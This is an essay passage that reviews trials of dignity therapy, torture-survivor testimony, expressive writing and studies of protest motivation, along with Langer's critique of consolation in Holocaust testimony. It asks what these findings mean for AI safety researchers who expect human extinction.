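A record may be valuable even if it does nothing for the person who makes it. Researchers can test whether it also helps that person, and the closest tests come from hospices and cancer clinics, where some dying patients receive dignity therapy, developed by the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov. Patients talk about their lives with a therapist and finish with a document to leave to someone they choose. "Dignity" here means a patient's sense of their own worth, not log odds.

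### A document for the people left behind

*Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (Chochinov, Kristjanson and colleagues, 2011) describes how dignity therapy is carried out. At a first meeting, the therapist shows the patient a list of questions about when the patient felt most alive, what the family should remember, what still needs saying, and what advice or instructions might help relatives later. A few days afterwards, the therapist records a conversation of about an hour with the patient. Someone transcribes and edits the recording, and within about four working days the therapist reads the whole text aloud so that the patient can correct it. Lichtensztajn wrote about some of the same things in his testament, when he asked people to remember his wife and daughter.

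In an early trial with 100 patients, 76% said the therapy had heightened their sense of dignity and 47% said it had increased their will to live. But the trial had no comparison group, and the patients may well have answered favorably out of gratitude to someone who had listened to them for two hours.

Chochinov's team then ran a randomised trial in Canada, the United States and Australia, with patients whose doctors expected them to live six months at most. The team assigned 165 people to dignity therapy, 140 to ordinary palliative care and 136 to client-centred care. The client-centred group met a research nurse as many times as the dignity therapy group had meetings, but the nurse kept to their illness and symptoms, did not pursue questions of meaning or purpose, and left them no document. This group helped the team tell whether patients benefited from dignity therapy itself or just from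 having someone attentive in the room.

Among the 326 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the main measures of distress, which included depression, anxiety, hopelessness and desire for death. Most patients had not been very distressed to begin with. When staff asked how much of a problem it was to feel that life no longer had meaning or purpose, the average answer was about 1.6, on a scale from 1 (no problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem). The team thinks this left little room for improvement, which is probably right, but it also means the trial provides very little evidence about people in despair.

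Patients did rate dignity therapy as more helpful, giving it 4.2 on a five-point scale of agreement, against 3.7 for client-centred care and 3.5 for ordinary care. They were also more likely to say that it had increased their sense of dignity and improved their quality of life. But dignity therapy and client-centred care both averaged 2.9, slightly below neutral, for having increased patients' will to live. This was the trial's closest measure of whether a record helps people carry on, and the result looks very different from the 47% in the early trial.

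The good ratings also call for some caution. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and those in ordinary care had no extra treatment to feel grateful for. Just over a third of those assigned to dignity therapy did not finish, compared with about a fifth in each of the other groups. Nearly all who did not finish had died or become too ill, so the ratings come from people well enough to complete the therapy.

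### Later trials

Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging Mortality*, got a better result on their main measure. They studied 579 cancer patients aged 55 or over at six American clinics. The clinics all began with usual care and switched to dignity therapy at different times, in random order. After statistical adjustment, patients who had the therapy scored a modest 1.8 points higher than the others on a dignity scale running from 7 to 35.

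The adjustment matters because the two groups finished almost level, at 26.2 and 26.3. The dignity therapy patients had started lower, possibly because every clinic was using the therapy by the time the pandemic came. They gained more, but it's hard to be sure how much of the gain was due to the therapy. They did not become significantly more prepared for death, or more likely to be at peace while knowing they were terminally ill.

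Wilkie and colleagues also asked patients whether they wanted doctors to prolong their lives or concentrate on comfort. Patients who made their document with a chaplain leaned a little further towards comfort than patients in usual care. This is weak evidence that farewell documents encourage people to give up, because the result missed the stricter threshold that the researchers had set in advance, and patients who worked with a nurse showed no clear shift. Choosing comfort in the last months of cancer is also often sensible, so it is a poor model for abandoning a fight that could still be won.

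Pooling the trials of dignity therapy has left its benefits uncertain. Zheng, Guo and colleagues combined nine trials with 871 patients in *Dignity therapy, psycho-spiritual well-being and quality of life in the terminally ill*. They found no significant gain in dignity, hope, spiritual well-being or quality of life, but they did find less anxiety and depression. Depression fell by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would leave the average treated patient less depressed than almost nine in ten untreated ones. That is a suspiciously large effect for about two hours of conversation, and it disappeared when they removed three trials with unusually favourable results. Those three trials may still have been right, so the conclusion about depression depends on which trials a reader trusts.

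The newest meta-analysis is weaker. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of selected existential therapies for death anxiety*, Harahap, Renidayati and colleagues (2026) pooled nine trials with 821 cancer patients, only some of whom had dignity therapy. They report the overall effect on death anxiety as statistically insignificant in the abstract but significant in the results section. It would be unwise to rely on their conclusion that dignity therapy worked best, because only two small trials support it. In one, the treated and untreated patients had nearly identical scores, 8.3 and 8.4. In the other, the treated patients scored much higher, which the reviewers attribute to a questionnaire where high scores are good.

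### Did it matter that someone would read it?

The 2011 trial contains a hint that it did. Patients who had made a document were much more likely than the others to say that the study had helped or would help their relatives, and that it had changed or could change how their relatives saw them. These were some of the biggest differences between the groups. The patients seem to have answered soon after receiving the final text, when few relatives could have spent much time with it. If so, their answers were based on how they expected their relatives to respond. Graber and Seksztajn were also relying on readers they expected to have.

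Vuksanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Dignity Therapy and Life Review for Palliative Care Patients*, tested the document's effect more directly. They gave one group of patients dignity therapy, gave another an identical interview without a document, and put a third on a waiting list. Zheng and colleagues report that dignity therapy was not significantly more helpful than the interview alone. But only 56 people completed the trial, fewer than 20 per group on average, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

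Other evidence suggests that people may not need a document to benefit from looking back. CAPC's *Psychotherapy for patients in palliative and hospice care* summarises a review of 27 studies, in which therapies based on recalling one's life had some of the strongest support. The review rated the evidence for dignity therapy as limited or of low quality.

The document may help the person who receives it as much as it helps the patient. In the early trial, 78% of family members said it comforted them in their grief. A few relatives in the 2011 trial were unhappy with theirs because they felt the patient had been too ill to answer fully or had been misrepresented in the text.

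None of these researchers compared patients who expected a reader with patients who wrote the same document expecting nobody to see it. That comparison would be cruel to arrange in a hospice, but it is the one that matters most for someone who expects human extinction.

### Testimony after torture

Survivors of political violence have used testimony as a treatment since at least the early 1980s. Two Chilean therapists, writing under pseudonyms, described it in 1983 as a way to both treat torture survivors and document what had happened to them. *Testimony ceremonies in Asia* traces the method's later use around the world. In a randomised trial of 26 torture survivors in Sri Lanka, those who gave testimony became significantly better at coping with everyday life. The researchers thought the method suited survivors who were seeking justice together.

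The trial was very small, with only twenty-six people. Therapists have also built testimony into narrative exposure therapy, in which people go through their traumatic memories in detail. Talking about a memory repeatedly may reduce the fear attached to it even if no one keeps a record, so an improvement doesn't show that the record helped. *Psychological, social, and welfare interventions for torture survivors* (Hamid, Patel and Williams, 2019) describes the wider evidence on treating torture survivors as mixed.

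One study followed 24 Holocaust survivors with schizophrenia in two Israeli hospital services, who each gave about three hours of video testimony. According to *The effectiveness and tolerability of trauma‐focused psychotherapies for psychotic symptoms*, their symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell by about 0.65 standard deviations, while their psychotic symptoms hardly changed. Nobody dropped out, and the study reported no harm. This is encouraging, because a cautious doctor might have thought these patients too fragile to testify. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention or might have happened anyway.

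### Writing without an audience

The psychologist James Pennebaker introduced expressive writing in 1986. In this method, people write about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a stressful event without worrying about spelling or grammar. Researchers may collect the pages, but the writer isn't trying to inform or persuade anyone, so expressive writing is closer than dignity therapy to making a record with no reader in mind.

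Expressive writing has small average benefits at best. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* notes that the largest meta-analysis found significant improvements in depression, anxiety and distress, but several others found little or nothing. *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* pooled 11 studies and found that patients who wrote were in no better mood than other patients, either within three months or later. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* describes another meta-analysis, which found no lasting effect on depression, though people did somewhat better with more sessions and a more specific topic. The paper says the researchers who did that meta-analysis recommended longer programmes guided by a counsellor.

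The trials of dignity therapy and expressive writing differ in too many ways to show whether writing helps more when it has a reader, as it does in dignity therapy. Dignity therapy patients had a trained therapist and were often asked about things they were proud of, while people doing expressive writing usually write alone about what troubles them most. Expressive writing achieves little, and dignity therapy looks better mainly in dying patients' opinions of it. Its results for depression and anxiety are about as patchy as those of expressive writing.

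### Protesting without expecting to win

Carrying on also means continuing to act, and the nearest research on this is about protesters. Many theories assume that people protest when they think it will work. In *Why do people engage in collective action?*, Hornsey, Blackwood and colleagues (2006) noted that studies had found only limited support for this assumption. They suspected that researchers had defined "working" too narrowly, since most had asked whether a protest would influence the people in power.

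They asked 231 people at a rally how effective it was in several other respects, and whether they intended to join future action. Among people who belonged to no organisation, those who thought the rally expressed their values or influenced the public were more likely to intend to join. Among members of an organisation, only the belief that the rally was building a movement made a difference. Expressing values is an expressive reason in the philosophers' sense. Winning over the public and building a movement are practical goals that a protest can achieve even if the government ignores it.

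*Resistance in repressive contexts* (Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 852 protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey. They were more willing to continue protesting if they thought they were helping to build a movement, identified with it, felt outrage at the state's repression, or felt morally obliged to act. Belief that protest would achieve its political aims was not the main predictor of whether they intended to continue. Those who saw greater risks from repression also tended to feel more outrage and more obligation, so danger seemed to make them more willing to protest.

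Building a movement is a smaller goal than changing a government, and people can make progress towards it while failing at the larger one. Yudkowsky wanted dignity points to work in much the same way. The surveys therefore lend some support to his idea that a smaller goal can keep people going, but they are less helpful for someone who doubts that even the smaller goal is possible.

Both studies measured what people said they would do. Many people who intend to go to the next demonstration stay home, and this may be especially common among those who expect it to fail. The participants in both studies were also already protesting, so anyone who had concluded that it was hopeless and given up was probably missing, as discouraged readers probably were from the comments under Yudkowsky's post.

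The direction of causation is also unclear. A sense of obligation may lead people to protest, but people who have already been arrested for protesting also have reason to conclude that it was their duty. To test which comes first, researchers would have to change what people believe and then observe what they do, but beliefs are hard to change. Anspach and Draguljić (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, report that the messages advocacy groups most often use to make people feel effective have failed to do so in recent studies.

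Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes a study of people who think change is impossible. The researchers expected that faith in the group's abilities would not motivate people unless they also had some hope. That seems plausible, because knowing that your side is well organised is no comfort if organisation can't help. If they are right, telling despairing AI researchers that their colleagues are talented would do little good. They would need either some hope or a reason to carry on that doesn't depend on it.

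Psychologists who study repression ask individuals about their motives, while sociologists and political scientists study censorship, legal restrictions and pressure on organisations. In their 2025 review, *Collective action under repressive conditions*, Ayanian, Adra and colleagues describe the field as fragmented and try to combine the two approaches. A protester's sense of duty may not last long if the police have closed every organisation that could give the protester something to do. The Warsaw fighters had comrades and tasks as well as a belief in honour.

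### Langer's objection

The literary scholar Lawrence Langer thinks people are far too eager to find consolation in accounts of atrocity. His book *Holocaust Testimonies* (1991) draws on hundreds of videotaped survivor interviews at Yale University. According to Publishers Weekly, he describes how people in the camps acted on impulse to stay alive, forming what he calls an "impromptu self". Many of them had to live afterwards with what that self had done or seen.

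Ten years later, Langer (2001) argued that survivors' life stories are also stories of death, including the death of part of the person telling them. He thought it futile to look for a rebirth of that part. He understood why people want something good to come out of something so bad, but said the wish "distorts the nature of the experience". In a talk reported in Facing History & Ourselves' *The Afterdeath of the Holocaust*, he said that the idea of redemption comes from trauma theorists, not from survivors' testimony, and warned that words such as "hero" and "martyr" shape how people react before they have listened. Elsewhere he has objected to saying that people murdered in gas chambers died with dignity.

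This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to use the Holocaust as a lesson in how to face catastrophe. Langer's evidence is his own reading of interviews, though, and another listener might hear more comfort in them. Rachel Auerbach thought that giving testimony helped survivors recover, and she and Langer could both be right. The patients in Israel had fewer symptoms after their interviews, but what they said may not have been consoling.

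Langer's objection only partly applies to the ghetto archive. Graber wrote that the three could die in peace, Seksztajn that she was calm, and Lichtensztajn that the Jews of Eastern Europe were a redeeming sacrifice. Later readers did not add any of this. The survivors Langer interviewed were looking back decades later at what they had lost, whereas these three writers were writing during the deportations and had just finished a difficult job.

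They were also writing for readers, and people often try to sound calm in a last letter. One 56-year-old woman in Chochinov's trial mostly wanted her family to know she was "okay with dying" so that they would move on. She may have meant it, but wanting them to move on gave her a good reason to write it even if she didn't.

The rest of the archive is much closer to what Langer describes. Ringelblum writes of shame, and Lichtensztajn rages at him. A reader who knows only the testaments' calmest sentences will get the consoling story Langer complains about.

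Langer has also written that the spirit offers almost no consolation to someone who is starving to death. The archive's staff mostly had relief jobs, but the refugees they interviewed often did not. We shouldn't assume that writing could have brought those refugees peace.

*Preempting the Holocaust*, a Wilson Quarterly review of a later book by Langer, describes a small group of "Holocaust fundamentalists" who go further and oppose nearly all attempts to draw parallels with the Holocaust or lessons from it. Their position seems too strict, since people can learn from how Oyneg Shabes stored its papers without finding anything uplifting in why it had to.

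### How close are these people to AI researchers?

None of these studies included people who expect human extinction, so applying the results to AI researchers involves a good deal of guesswork. AI safety writers such as Ruby and Yudkowsky have described what they think works for them, but we can't tell from their personal accounts how they would have done without it.

Dying patients, like these researchers, expect death and think about what to leave behind. But a patient with weeks to live can usually do nothing more about the illness and expects their children to outlive them. A researcher who expects extinction may be healthy, has a job that might affect the outcome, and fears for the people who would read whatever they leave behind. The most popular feature of dignity therapy, that it helps the family, would therefore matter much less to the researcher.

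Torture survivors are a more distant comparison, because therapists help them with memories of past events, while the researchers dread a future one. Protesters are more like the researchers in one way, because they choose to keep acting against poor odds. But protesters who lose can usually try again the following year, and the movement they helped to build may outlast the government. Even a pessimist about AI can build a movement if there are a few years left, as MIRI is now trying to do, but this makes less sense for someone who expects only months.

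Health workers may be a better comparison, since they must keep doing a stressful job while the threat continues. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review, finds that expressive writing helped most consistently with depression and post-traumatic stress. In one study, the average depression score fell from 3.9 to 3.0, a small effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Anxiety hardly changed, from 7.4 to 7.3. That is discouraging, because dread of a future catastrophe is probably more like anxiety than like depression or post-traumatic stress.

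An AI researcher who wants to write something for a friend or a child has little reason not to. On present evidence, they will probably be glad they did but shouldn't expect to feel much less afraid. Nobody knows whether they would work longer or better afterwards.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning volunteers to write an account for a named colleague, write one and then destroy it, or write nothing. Six months later, they could compare how distressed the volunteers were and whether they were still working on the problem. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on the health workers' depression, the study would need roughly 190 people in each group, so several organisations would have to take part.
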